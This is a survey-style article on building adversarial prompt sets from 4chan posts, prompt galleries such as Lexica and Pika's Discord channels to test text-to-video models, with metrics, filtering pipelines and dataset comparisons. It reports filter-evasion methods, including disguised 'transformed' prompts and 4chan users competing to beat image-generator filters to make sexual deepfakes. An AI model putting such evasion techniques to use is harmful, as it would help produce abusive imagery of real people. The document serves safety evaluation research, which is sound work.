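# Building adversarial prompt sets for text-to-video models from imageboards, prompt galleries and other public communities

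## What a community-sourced prompt set is and what it is for

A text-to-video model is an AI system that generates a video from a written description, called a prompt. These models can produce gore, pornography, hate propaganda or footage of events that never happened, and finding out how readily a model does so requires testing it. Testers usually send the same fixed collection of prompts, called a prompt set, to each model and judge the resulting videos. A prompt set is community-sourced when its text comes from public places online where people were writing for their own purposes, such as forums, galleries of generated pictures and chat channels for trying out a model.

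Researchers used early sets of this kind to test image generators. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), more than 4,500 prompts that users had written for the image model Stable Diffusion. *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum for images and text, and from Lexica, a searchable website of generated images and their prompts. *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (Pang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) then used the 4chan and Lexica text to test video models.

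### How a service handles a request

A commercial video service puts safety filters around its model to block prompts and outputs judged harmful. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the usual sequence at Runway, a company that sells video generation. The user submits a prompt, perhaps with an image. Classifiers scan it, and if it passes, the model generates the video. The classifiers then scan the video, and the service shows or blocks it.

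OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the same two checkpoints, calling them input blocking and output blocking. Output blocking checks video frames and a transcript of the audio to catch what the prompt filter missed. OpenAI has since closed the service, and a notice now on its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) lists the Sora product as unavailable as of 26 April 2026. OpenAI still uses both blocks in ChatGPT Images 2.5, a newer image generator, and adds a refusal stage before them.

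A request can therefore end in a blocked prompt, a blocked video, a harmless video or a harmful one. In some systems, the model itself can also refuse. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle several media, distinguishes a system-level refusal, where the user gets an error message or nothing, from a model-level refusal, where the model writes that it declines.

Live streaming changes this order because the viewer sees the video while the model is still making it. Runway checks frames during the stream, in under half a second on average, and checks the complete video again before anyone can download or share it. McDowell explains that Runway does the second check because a frame can look fine alone but be a problem in the context of the whole video. Researchers call harm that appears only in the sequence of frames "temporal risk."

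Many models have no filters. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven text-to-video models, and the four open-source ones refused nothing. Testers sometimes remove a filter deliberately, as Qu and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion's built-in one to see what kinds of unsafe image the model could make. Results from such tests describe the model alone, while results obtained through a company's website or programming interface describe the model and its filters together. The two are easy to confuse when a table lists them side by side.

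### The unsafe rate and the blocked requests

The headline number in most of these studies is an unsafe rate, the share of test prompts that yield content judged harmful:

$$\text{unsafe rate} = \frac{\text{number of harmful videos}}{\text{number of prompts sent}}$$

The formula assumes one video per prompt. Its denominator is the problem. Suppose two services each receive the same 200 prompts. Service A blocks 120 of them and delivers 80 videos, 20 of them harmful. Service B blocks nothing and delivers 200 videos, 30 of them harmful.

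| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 200 | 200 |
| Requests blocked | 120 | 0 |
| Videos delivered | 80 | 200 |
| Harmful videos | 20 | 30 |
| Unsafe rate, blocked requests counted as safe | 20/200 = 10% | 30/200 = 15% |
| Unsafe rate, blocked requests left out | 20/80 = 25% | 30/200 = 15% |

Service A is the safer of the two by one count and the more dangerous by the other, and both counts are correct. The rate that includes blocked requests in the denominator measures how often a person who sends these prompts to the service gets a harmful video. Excluding blocked requests gives the rate of harmful videos among prompts that got past the filter. This second rate is harder to compare across services because each filter lets through a different selection of prompts, probably without the most blatant ones.

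Potter and colleagues include blocked requests in the denominator of both rates they report. The bypass rate is the share of all prompts that the system fails to refuse, and the harmful content generation rate is the share of all prompts that end in a harmful output. On direct harmful requests, Amazon's Nova Reel had a bypass rate of 19% and a harmful rate of 8%, while the open-source model OpenSora 1.2 had 100% and 46%. OpenSora's harmful rate was nearly six times Nova Reel's, almost entirely because Nova Reel refused most of the requests. About 42% of the requests Nova Reel let through (8% divided by 19%) produced a harmful video, close to OpenSora's 46%.

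*UniSAFE* finds something similar in image-capable models. Its "non-harmful rate" counts both refusals and outputs with the lowest risk rating, and the paper also reports the two separately. GPT-5 had a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 in every task, but most of GPT-5's non-harmful results were refusals.

A company's own figures may use yet another denominator. For Sora 2, OpenAI generated test videos with a "helpful-only" version of the model, one meant to comply with requests, and then measured how much of the unsafe material the production filters caught. In the violence and gore category, they caught 95.1%. The remaining 4.9% is a share of unsafe content rather than of prompts, so it is not an unsafe rate. OpenAI also reports that the filters let through 97% of harmless content in the same category. An unsafe rate does not count false blocks, so a service that blocked everything would have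 an unsafe rate of zero.

Some studies count unsafe outputs, and others count prompts that produce at least one unsafe output. Qu and colleagues report that 14.56% of the images they generated, across four models and four prompt sets, were unsafe. If a model makes three images for a prompt and one is unsafe, the rate is one in three by the first method and one in one by the second.

### Three things that papers call adversarial

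Writers in this field apply the words "adversarial" and "unsafe" to prompts that work in quite different ways.

The simplest case is an openly harmful request, which Potter and colleagues call a "vanilla" prompt. A prompt filter ought to stop these requests, so they test whether a service has a working filter.

A filter-evading prompt seeks the same result as a direct request, in wording that a safety filter does not recognise. Potter and colleagues made a "transformed" version of their requests, rewritten to look benign. Nova Reel let through 54% of the disguised requests against 19% of the direct ones, and its harmful rate rose from 8% to 11%. In the other six models the harmful rate fell. CogVideoX-5B, which has no filter, went from 45% to 26%, and even Luma, which does block requests, let more through but produced fewer harmful videos. Potter and colleagues attribute the drop to weak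 models that could not render the more complicated scenes. Disguising requests therefore increases harmful output only where a filter was blocking many of the direct ones.

A harmless prompt can also yield a harmful video without anyone intending it. OpenAI called such results "spurious content" in early work on its image generator DALL-E 2. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) repeats the example of a request for toys that returns pictures of real guns. *Safe Latent Diffusion* found that some ordinary users' prompts had a high probability of producing inappropriate images despite a low toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate of how abusive or offensive a text is. Adding a picture further widens the gap between how harmless the input looks and how harmful the output is. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 392 pairs of a text prompt and a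 starting image, and in many of them the text and image are each innocuous on their own. One case combines photographs of two presidential candidates with an instruction to make them hug.

The fix depends on the case. When a harmless prompt goes wrong, the fault lies in the model or the output filter, and a stricter prompt filter would mostly block reasonable requests. If a test set mixes all three kinds and reports one average, a developer cannot tell which part to repair.

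Published work does not use "adversarial" consistently. *DataPerf* (2022), which includes an early plan for the Adversarial Nibbler contest, divides prompts by intention into ostensibly benign ones and "subversive" ones meant to get past filters. Quaye and colleagues, reporting on the contest itself, use "implicitly adversarial" for any prompt that seems safe but produces an unsafe image, which can cover both groups. Pang and colleagues reserve "adversarial" for prompts altered by an optimisation procedure and call their forum and gallery text unsafe. OpenAI applies the word to everything its testers wrote for Sora 2. Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023), in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, drew over 1,000 "potential adversarial inputs" from existing test sets, and a collection made that way can inherit several of these meanings.

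For community text, the workable definition of an adversarial prompt is the broad one, which covers any prompt that a tester chooses because it is likely to elicit a harmful video, whether or not it asks for one openly. A narrower definition requires knowing what the writer meant. The Adversarial Nibbler organisers could ask their participants, but scraped text comes with no record of intent, and inferring it from the words is hard even for professionals. Quaye and colleagues hired 14 raters trained in safety annotation and included items with known answers. The raters matched those answers 92% of the time when judging images and 82% when judging the text.

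### Where the prompts come from

Community sources differ most in what their text was written for. On an imageboard, a forum where usually anonymous users post images and text, people write to each other. A 4chan post may be vicious and vivid, but it was not written as a prompt, and Qu and colleagues found raw posts too noisy and full of slang to serve as prompts without selection. A prompt gallery such as Lexica shows generated images or videos beside the prompts that made them, so its text was written for a model and has a known result. In a generation channel, a public chat channel where users send prompts to a model and receive the results, the text is the request itself. Gallery prompts can also come from generation channels. Lexica's, for example, came from the official Stable Diffusion server on Discord, a chat platform.

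Researchers write other prompts by hand or have a language model write them, and often do both. Potter and colleagues drafted requests, had GPT-4o polish them and checked the results, ending with ten for each sub-category of harm. Prompts from contests and hired testers fall in between, because real people write them, but in order to make a model fail. Quaye and colleagues had 88 such contributors in their first round. Automated attacks use software to search for wording that makes a model produce harmful output. Miao, Zhu and colleagues combine prompts from users, GPT-4 and automated attacks in *T2VSafetyBench*.

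The argument for using community prompts is that real people wrote them. Qu and colleagues chose 4chan and Lexica because they wanted non-synthetic prompts likely to produce unsafe images, and Miao and colleagues say that user prompts better reflect what models encounter in real use. Some evidence suggests that invented prompts are a poor substitute. Miao and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to repeat itself even when told to vary its prompts, and they had to remove near-duplicates by hand. In I2P, there was no apparent correlation between the frequent words in the prompts and the inappropriate images they produced, which suggests that a researcher working from a list of alarming words would not have thought of many of these prompts.

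This supports a claim about wording more than one about frequency. Someone did write each sentence, but the researchers went looking for the worst material, so the prompts don't show how often users send anything like them. Qu and colleagues describe their harmful sets as a measure of the worst case, in which an adversary sets out to misuse the model, and use captions of everyday photographs as a harmless baseline. 4chan text is weaker evidence even about wording, because it shows how people talk on a forum and only by analogy what they would ask of a video generator.

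### Why the first video studies used image prompts

Pang and colleagues started with prompts from Qu and colleagues and from the I2P set, both made for image models, because most video models at the time were built on an image model, Stable Diffusion. Developers added layers to handle time, froze the layers that handle the content of a picture, and trained only the new ones on video. The resulting model represents a scene the same way the original image model does, so a prompt that had already produced an unsafe image with the original was worth trying.

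Pang and colleagues started with 5,607 generated videos and removed duplicates and poor-quality results, which left 2,112. They then had 403 online participants view 30 videos each, and counted 937 videos as unsafe. That is about one in six of the original pool, enough to show that the models could generate unsafe videos.

Researchers also had few other sources of text-to-video prompts. VidProM, a collection of 1.67 million prompts that real users wrote for video models, aimed to be the first dataset of its type, according to *Distinguish Any Fake Videos* (2024).

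Even if the backbone argument holds, prompts borrowed from still-image sources are poorly suited to testing temporal risk, because they describe a single moment and temporal risk requires a sequence. Potter and colleagues also started from an image benchmark and had to turn its static scenes into moving ones. They wrote new prompts by hand for temporal risk and for physical harm, such as flashing that can trigger epileptic seizures.

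## Turning imageboard posts into prompts

Qu and colleagues made their 4chan prompt set by filtering an archive of 134 million posts down to 500 sentences, using Stable Diffusion to make the final selection. The sentences come from political forum discussions in 2016 and 2017, years before Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, so the filters had to find sentences that could work as descriptions of a picture.

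The posts come from *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), an archive by Papasavva and colleagues. It covers 4chan's Politically Incorrect board (/pol/) from June 2016 to November 2019. 4chan permanently deletes old threads, so studying this period requires an archive.

| Step | Text remaining | Share kept from previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of /pol/ | 134 million posts | |
| Posts from 30 June 2016 to 31 July 2017 | 13 million posts | 9.7% |
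| Sentences with the syntax of image captions | 59,409 sentences | about 0.46% |
| Severe-toxicity score above 0.8 | 2,470 sentences | 4.2% |
| Best depicted by Stable Diffusion | 500 sentences | 20% |

The 0.46% is the ratio of sentences that passed to posts. A post can hold several sentences, so the share of sentences that passed was lower. The final set contains one sentence for every 26,000 of the 13 million posts.

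Qu and colleagues first narrowed the archive by date, using the same period as Qu's earlier work on hateful memes. At the archive's average rate, people would have made more than 40 million posts in those thirteen months, so the 13 million are probably only part of the total. The period includes the 2016 US presidential election and the first months of the Trump administration, which must have shaped what people wrote about on a politics board.

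### Sentences built like captions

Board slang led to unnatural images with random letters in them, so Qu and colleagues looked for 4chan sentences with the grammar of a picture description. They used MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with captions such as "A woman carrying a surfboard on the shore of the beach." They extracted the captions' syntactic patterns and kept the 4chan sentences that matched one.

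The simplest match of this kind replaces each word with its part of speech. The surfboard caption becomes article, noun, participle, article, noun, and so on. A forum sentence with the same sequence passes, whatever its words mean.

This test removes most conversational text, including questions, half-sentences and replies that make no sense without the post above them. It probably also removes commands, because captions rarely contain them. A post demanding to see something would therefore tend to fail, even though it is the nearest thing on a forum to a real prompt.

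The filter lets through some sentences that describe no scene. Slang nouns fit the same slot as ordinary nouns, and a sentence of the form "the X is a Y" can just as easily be an insult as a description of a photograph. The only example that Qu and colleagues print from the finished set is such an insult, a coarse dismissal of a presidential campaign. The surviving prompts also average only 8 words, which leaves little room for a setting or an action. The MS COCO captions average 11 words and the prompts from Lexica average 17.

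### The toxicity score

Qu and colleagues next searched the 59,409 sentences that had the grammar of a caption for abusive ones. They scored each sentence with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates text between 0 and 1 on six attributes, including threat, insult and severe toxicity. They kept sentences with a severe-toxicity score above 0.8, a threshold they took from earlier research on content moderation. This removed about 96% of the sentences.

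Jigsaw built the service to moderate comments, and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion." A person testing an image or video model instead needs to know whether a picture of what the sentence describes would be harmful. A string of abuse can score very high without depicting anything, while a calm, detailed description of a mutilated body may contain no rude word.

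Only 1% of Qu and colleagues' Lexica prompts counted as toxic, yet the Lexica set produced unsafe images more often than the 4chan set did. If they had also applied the toxicity filter to Lexica, they would have discarded nearly all of its prompts. The largest known gap in the 4chan procedure is therefore that it misses politely worded requests for harmful pictures.

Perspective's scores can also understate coded hate, such as dogwhistles, which are terms with an innocent public meaning and a hostile one that insiders recognise. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) tested this with 7,665 sentences, made by inserting ordinary group names, slurs or dogwhistles into 237 hateful sentence templates. The versions with dogwhistles received lower average scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack, whether the terms were racist, antisemitic or transphobic. The templates were the same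 for all three kinds of term, so the difference came from the term itself.

This weakness matters for a filter applied to /pol/, where coded terms are common. We can't tell from the test how many coded sentences Qu and colleagues lost, but it suggests that the loss was systematic.

The score is also sometimes too high. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service and describes evidence that it over-flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and content about LGBTQIA+ people. In one of Jigsaw's early evaluations, harmless sentences scored as toxic merely because they named an identity. Some of the 2,470 sentences may have passed for similar reasons.

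Jigsaw normalises the scores against a collection in which half the comments are toxic, and a score of 0.8 reflects the classifier's confidence under that assumption. Hartmann and colleagues explain that it does not measure severity or the share of readers who would object. A high threshold therefore selects the sentences that the classifier recognises most easily. These are likely to be the most openly abusive ones, which a service's own prompt filter should also catch easily.

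### What Stable Diffusion could draw

Many of the 2,470 sentences still produced poor or unnatural images. In the last step, Qu and colleagues used an early version of Stable Diffusion to generate three images from each sentence and measured how well sentence and image matched, which they call descriptiveness.

They calculated it with BLIP, an image-captioning model with two encoders. One turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for an image. Training places texts and images with similar content close together. The usual way to compare two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

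$$\text{similarity}(p, x) = \frac{T(p) \cdot I(x)}{\lVert T(p) \rVert \, \lVert I(x) \rVert}$$

Here $T(p)$ is the embedding of the prompt and $I(x)$ is the embedding of the image. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Actual scores are well below 1. Across the three harmful prompt sets that Qu and colleagues used, Stable Diffusion's images averaged 0.40, and those from an open replica of DALL-E 2 averaged 0.31.

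CLIP, a better-known model, can do the same job, but Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process its prompts. If CLIP interprets a slang word as the name of an animal, Stable Diffusion will draw the animal and CLIP will score the picture as a good match. BLIP was trained separately, so it is less likely to make the same mistake.

Similarity doesn't measure harm, so a harmless picture that fits its sentence scores higher than a disturbing one that doesn't. The cut also keeps the 500 top-ranked prompts even if some of them are poor, which may be how an insult with no scene in it reached the final set.

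The more serious problem is that the ranking reflects only one model's behavior. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran the 500 prompts on newer image generators and looked closely at 50 of them, chosen for varied and complex language. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images for 80% of this sample, mostly garbled shapes or pictures of the text itself. The rate was still 75.5% after the researchers replaced the offensive words with mild ones, so the damage came from the sentences themselves and had little to do with the obscenity. Of five multimodal language models, which combine a language model's reading of the prompt with image generation, three produced no damaged images from the original prompts, and the other two did so 4.5% of the time.

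The sample was chosen to be hard, so the whole set would give a lower figure. Even so, a researcher who repeated the last filter with one of these newer models would probably keep a different 500 prompts, including figurative and slangy sentences that the old model turned into noise. Filtering with Stable Diffusion also biases comparisons between models, because the set contains only prompts that it handled relatively well.

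The caption filter and the similarity score also favour sentences that describe a single moment, so the set is an even weaker test of temporal risk in video.

### Repeating the procedure without Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives February 2026 as the end of new usage requests for Perspective API and 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. As of early December 2026, only researchers who already have access can still run the toxicity step as Qu and colleagues did.

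Exact repetition was doubtful long before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without announcing every change, and the scores changed. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text snippets that other researchers had scored before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the snippets in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

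The highest scores changed most, which is a problem for a procedure with a threshold of 0.8. The original collection had 25,000 full snippets with toxicity scores of 0.75 or more, and the rescored one had 5,228. Those are general toxicity scores, but Pozzobon and colleagues found that severe toxicity, the attribute Qu and colleagues used, shifted even more. The figure of 2,470 therefore depends on the version of Perspective that was running when Qu and colleagues made their selection.

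Stored toxicity scores help a little. The *Raiders of the Lost Kek* archive includes them for its posts, so a researcher could use them as a filter, but each score applies to a whole post rather than to any one sentence in it. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. They recommend using these scores only as a fixed reference for historical comparison, and the release doesn't provide a way to score new posts.

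None of the replacements is equivalent to Perspective. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects the same idea of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service but can change the underlying model, which is how the trouble with Perspective began. With open-weight safety models such as Llama Guard, researchers write their own definition of harm into the model's instructions. Two teams using the same model can therefore select different sentences unless they also publish their instructions.

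This last option may still suit the purpose better than Perspective did, because a researcher could ask whether a sentence describes a harmful scene and check a sample of the answers by hand. It would be a new procedure, so its yield could not be compared directly with the old 2,470.

The shutdown doesn't affect the finished prompts. Qu and colleagues published all 500 in August 2023, and anyone can still run them on a new model. But the shutdown prevents researchers from applying the same selection to 4chan posts from another year and attributing any difference to the posts.

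### Threads that ask for images and videos

Since Qu and colleagues made their selection, 4chan users have begun discussing image and video generators on the site, and some trade prompts. The best-known case came to light in early 2024, after fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced them to 4chan. According to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024), users there had spent weeks competing daily to get past the filters of commercial image generators and make sexual images of prominent women, including singers and politicians.

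CBS News reported that the users treated this as a kind of game. A press article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, reported that they complimented each other's images and asked for the prompts behind them. Graphika analyst Cristina López G. said that the "challenge" motivated the users and that they saw new restrictions as one more obstacle. The reports rely on Graphika's analysis, so they don't corroborate each other as much as independent reports would.

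These people were competing to write prompts that beat particular filters in early 2024, and they shared wording that had worked. A prompt set made from that wording would mainly test whether those filters had since improved.

Other threads have political aims. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, studied images from April to July 2024 connected with "memetic warfare" threads on /pol/, where users compare image generators, share guides and make propaganda, satire and memes. Of the 66 AI-generated images they examined, 69.7% showed recognisable figures and 28.8% had antisemitic content. These percentages are weak evidence about the board as a whole, because more than 800 of the roughly 900 images in the initial set came from a Twitter account whose owner chooses which 4chan material to repost.

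The largest text collection concerns sexual images of real people. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from threads on 4chan's random board between June and November 2025. Users mostly shared and discussed generated images. Only 2.2% of posts mentioned prompts, while 4.9% mentioned LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a model, often to one person's likeness. The researchers counted these mentions by keyword, so they may have missed prompts pasted without comment. Still, the numbers suggest that the prompt's wording contributes little to the results shared on this board. Someone who copied a prompt from such a thread and ran it on an unmodified model might get nothing like the original result.

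Even within 4chan, requests differ by board. In the threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 6,098 posts requested content involving a celebrity and 190 requested content involving a private person. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found that requests about private people outnumbered those about celebrities nearly three to one on the Adult Requests board. They collected 41 days of posts from January to March 2026 and identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual items, of which 34% were videos. About 60% of the videos targeted private people. The classifier that separated celebrities from others was 88% accurate on 100 test images, so the exact shares are uncertain.

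Cui and colleagues attribute the shift towards private people partly to easier technology, since one photograph is now enough to make a video of someone. They also attribute it to the request board itself, where users say whom they want to see, often someone they know, whereas on a marketplace or model-sharing site the people who make the material decide what to offer.

A request on that board is much closer to a video prompt than anything in the 2016 archive, because its author explicitly asks for a generated result. It is still addressed to another person, who chooses the model and presumably writes the prompt. It also usually comes with a photograph of the target. A tester who keeps only the text is often left with a few words that name an act but no person or setting. Giving those words to a text-to-video model would test a different request from the one the user made.

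## Collecting prompts from galleries and generation channels

Text from prompt galleries and generation channels doesn't need most of the filtering that 4chan posts do, because people wrote it for a generator. The difficulty is finding the harmful prompts among millions of ordinary ones. Researchers have searched galleries by keyword, and they have downloaded whole chat channels and scored the text afterwards, but each method misses a different part of the harmful material.

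### The Lexica searches

In late 2022 Lexica held more than five million images made with Stable Diffusion. Qu and colleagues twice used its search interface, which returned the 50 images closest to a text query, along with their prompts.

Qu and colleagues ran the first search in November 2022, before they had decided which kinds of image to count as unsafe. They searched for 34 terms from the content policy for OpenAI's DALL-E and collected 1,577 different prompts. They then gave these prompts and the 2,470 toxic 4chan sentences to Stable Diffusion, which generated 12,141 images. Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, flagged 4,840 of them. The researchers grouped the flagged images by visual similarity, studied examples from each group and identified five harm categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political.

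For the second search, Qu and colleagues chose 66 terms, between 11 and 17 for each category, and collected 404 prompts. Pang and colleagues reused these Lexica prompts for video models, and Leng and colleagues were still using them in 2026. The sexual terms came from a word list in earlier research, and the violent ones from the documentation of Hive, a commercial moderation tool. The hate terms came from research, Hive's documentation and Anti-Defamation League material. The political terms came from a list in Qu's earlier study of hateful memes. For disturbing content, Qu and colleagues searched Lexica for "disturbing images" and picked words that appeared often in the prompts it returned.

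The I2P set also comes from Lexica. *Safe Latent Diffusion* used 26 keywords and phrases for seven kinds of inappropriate content and collected the prompts of the top 250 images for each keyword or phrase. Removing duplicates left 4,703 of at most 6,500 prompts.

| Collection | Search terms | Images per term | Different prompts | Prompts per term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, first search | 34 | up to 50 | 1,577 | 46 |
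| Qu and colleagues, second search | 66 | up to 50 | 404 | 6 |
| I2P | 26 | up to 250 | 4,703 | 181 |

The drop from 46 prompts per term to six is odd. Qu and colleagues mention only removing duplicates, while Pang and colleagues, describing the same set, mention data cleaning. Heavily overlapping results or an extra round of screening could explain the drop. Qu and colleagues share the 66 terms only with researchers who request them, so anyone who wants to check by rerunning the search has to ask for the terms first.

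### What the search terms decide

A keyword search collects prompts for categories that someone chose beforehand. The first Lexica search used terms from OpenAI's policy, so it looked for what OpenAI had banned from its own product. Qu and colleagues derived their five categories from images rather than a list, but Stable Diffusion had generated those images from 4chan insults and prompts found with policy terms. A harm that neither source covered, such as a convincing fake of a bank run, could be included only by accident.

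The terms for disturbing content are a partial exception. They came from Lexica's users, but the researchers chose the phrase that started the search.

Search terms also affect how many prompts each category gets, and a shortage can limit studies that reuse the dataset years later. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used I2P both to train a safer image generator and to test it. The plan was to use 200 training prompts and 100 test prompts in each of the seven categories, but the hate category had only 47 prompts left for testing.

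A sample of 47 gives a rough estimate. If a model's true unsafe rate is 40%, and each prompt counts once, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{47}} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 percentage points either way, against 10 points for the categories with 100 prompts. Two models would have to differ a good deal on hate before such a test could separate them. The scarcity tells us little about how often people ask for hateful images, because it depends on the terms the I2P team wrote and on how far their results overlapped.

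### Why the results often lack the search term

Lexica's search ranked stored images by how close their CLIP embeddings were to that of the search term, without using the prompts. A search for a violent word could therefore return prompts that didn't contain it. For example, a search for "blood" could return a calm sentence about a medieval surgeon if the resulting picture was bloody.

This lets a gallery search find prompts that produce inappropriate images without toxic wording, which the toxicity filter on 4chan posts was bad at finding. Only 1.5% of the I2P prompts count as toxic, yet 39% of the images Stable Diffusion produced from them were rated inappropriate. The I2P team generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if Q16 or a nudity detector flagged it. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. The team warns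 that Q16 tends to flag unobjectionable images and estimates a false positive rate of roughly 9%, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower.

The other 61% of the images passed both detectors. One reason is that a similarity search returns the closest 250 images even when few of them are close. Another is that an image generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. The search picked a prompt because one of its pictures looked bad, and new pictures from that prompt will look less bad on average.

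I2P is therefore a poor source of openly harmful text. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) used only 340 harmful prompts from I2P, about 7% of the dataset, because the detector it tested reads only text. Anyone testing a prompt filter would face the same shortage. The remaining prompts are more useful for testing an output filter, which checks the image regardless of the prompt.

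Similarity search also reproduces the associations in the images it searches. *Safe Latent Diffusion* retrieved the 100 images in Stable Diffusion's training data that were closest to a neutral phrase combining "Japanese" and "body." Explicit nudity made up 90% of the results, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. If a gallery's images have the same slant, a search for sexual content will return more prompts about some groups of women than about others, even if the researcher names no group.

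Lexica prompts may also make Stable Diffusion look less safe relative to other models. In Qu and colleagues' results, the 404 Lexica prompts led to unsafe images 39.3% of the time with Stable Diffusion, 33.3% with DALL-E mini, 24.8% with Latent Diffusion, an older relative of Stable Diffusion, and 13.6% with the replica of DALL-E 2. With the 4chan prompts, Latent Diffusion was worse than Stable Diffusion, at 22.0% against 18.1%. People had written the Lexica prompts for Stable Diffusion, in the style that worked best with it, and the search then selected them by the images Stable Diffusion had made from them. This probably explains some of the gap. Any such effect should carry over mainly to video models built on Stable Diffusion.

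### Selecting by the picture instead

Some researchers select prompts by the images attached to them instead of using search terms. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), which compared successive versions of Stable Diffusion, considered only prompt-image pairs whose image was already flagged "not safe for work". It drew 200 of these pairs at random from I2P and another 200 from DiffusionDB, a much larger collection. Leng and colleagues took 220 I2P prompts selected in this way.

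The method finds both harmless-looking and blatant prompts without requiring researchers to guess the vocabulary. But what counts as harmful depends on a classifier. The prompts in *Image-Perfect Imperfections* came mostly from users and were mainly sexually explicit. We would expect this if the classifiers detect nudity more reliably than, say, antisemitism.

*A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) describes a different use for such pairs. The developers of ART, an automated system for testing image generators, collected prompts and their unsafe images from open prompt websites and used them to train models that write new, safe-looking prompts likely to cause unsafe images. The community prompts influence the test prompts but do not appear among them, so evaluators who use ART's output cannot claim that real users wrote it.

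### Gate2AI, Civitai and the state of the galleries

Few other galleries appear in this research. Miao and colleagues name Gate2AI in a single line, as one of four places where they found users' prompts for *T2VSafetyBench*, alongside VidProM, I2P and a dataset called UnsafeBench. They describe all four as containing text-to-video prompts, which is wrong for I2P at least, so the line is weak evidence of what Gate2AI contributed.

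Safety researchers do not seem to have built a prompt set from Civitai in 2025 or 2026, though this community site for users of image generators looks like an obvious source. The clearest use of it is in *AIGCBench* (2024), which tests the quality of videos from models that animate a still image. *AIGCBench* took words that Civitai users often entered and combined them at random in a template of subject, behavior, background and style. This produced 3,000 prompts, none of them written by a user.

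The recent studies mostly reuse Lexica prompts from 2022. Anyone can download I2P, whereas repeating a gallery search requires the site to be running and its search to work as before. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2023) note in *DIFFUSIONDB* that Lexica has never released its database. A live gallery's contents also change. By the time the I2P team searched Lexica, the site had added its own image generator, which the team found made pictures that Stable Diffusion's safety checker would have withheld. Users writing prompts there worked under looser rules than the people who first filled the gallery. A researcher planning a new collection should check that the site still works and save the search results with their date, since a later search may not reproduce them.

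### A million requests to a video model

*VidProM* (Wang and Yang, 2024) is the main source of prompts that people actually sent to a video model. Wang and Yang downloaded the messages from ten public channels on the Discord server of Pika, which has a commercial text-to-video model. The messages run from July 2023 to February 2024, and Pika's terms allowed non-commercial reuse.

Wang and Yang extracted the prompts and their timestamps automatically. They removed prompts with a starting image, because the images were not public, and prompts with no video attached. After removing exact duplicates, they had 1,672,243 prompts. They kept Pika's video for each prompt and generated three more with open models.

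These prompts suit video better than anything from Lexica because they describe movement, changes of scene and sometimes duration. Nearly 60,000 have more than 70 words, compared with about 15,000 in DiffusionDB, which is slightly larger. Image-model users often asked for paintings, while video users asked more for ordinary human activity such as walking. The video prompts are therefore a much better starting point for temporal risk, although Pika's videos lasted only three seconds, which left little time for a sequence of events.

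Wang and Yang scored every prompt with Detoxify, the open substitute for Perspective mentioned earlier. It gives six probabilities, for toxicity, obscenity, identity attack, insult, threat and sexual explicitness. Fewer than 0.5% of the prompts, or at most about 8,400, scored above 0.2.

This is not the share of harmful requests, because none of the six scores covers gore, dangerous instructions or political deception. Detoxify also makes many errors on prompts. DiffusionDB applied it to its own collection and checked a sample by hand. At a threshold of 0.5, annotators judged only 36% of the flagged prompts unsafe, and Detoxify found about 67% of the unsafe ones. Pika's users may have written differently, but there is no reason to expect Detoxify to be much more accurate on their prompts.

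### Removing prompts that mean the same

People usually send a prompt more than once, changing a word or adding a camera angle each time, so a raw log contains long runs of nearly identical requests. If thirty of them enter a test set, one person's idea counts thirty times.

Wang and Yang therefore made a second version in which no two prompts are too similar in meaning. They used an OpenAI model to turn each prompt into an embedding of 3,072 numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, about 1.4 trillion in all. If a pair scored above 0.8, they deleted the prompt that came earlier in the list. Finding the similar pairs took a little over half an hour on eight GPUs.

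This left 1,038,805 prompts, or 62% of the total. The same procedure left 739,010 of DiffusionDB's 1,819,808 prompts, or 41%, so its image prompts were more repetitive. VidProM also covers eight months, compared with one month for DiffusionDB.

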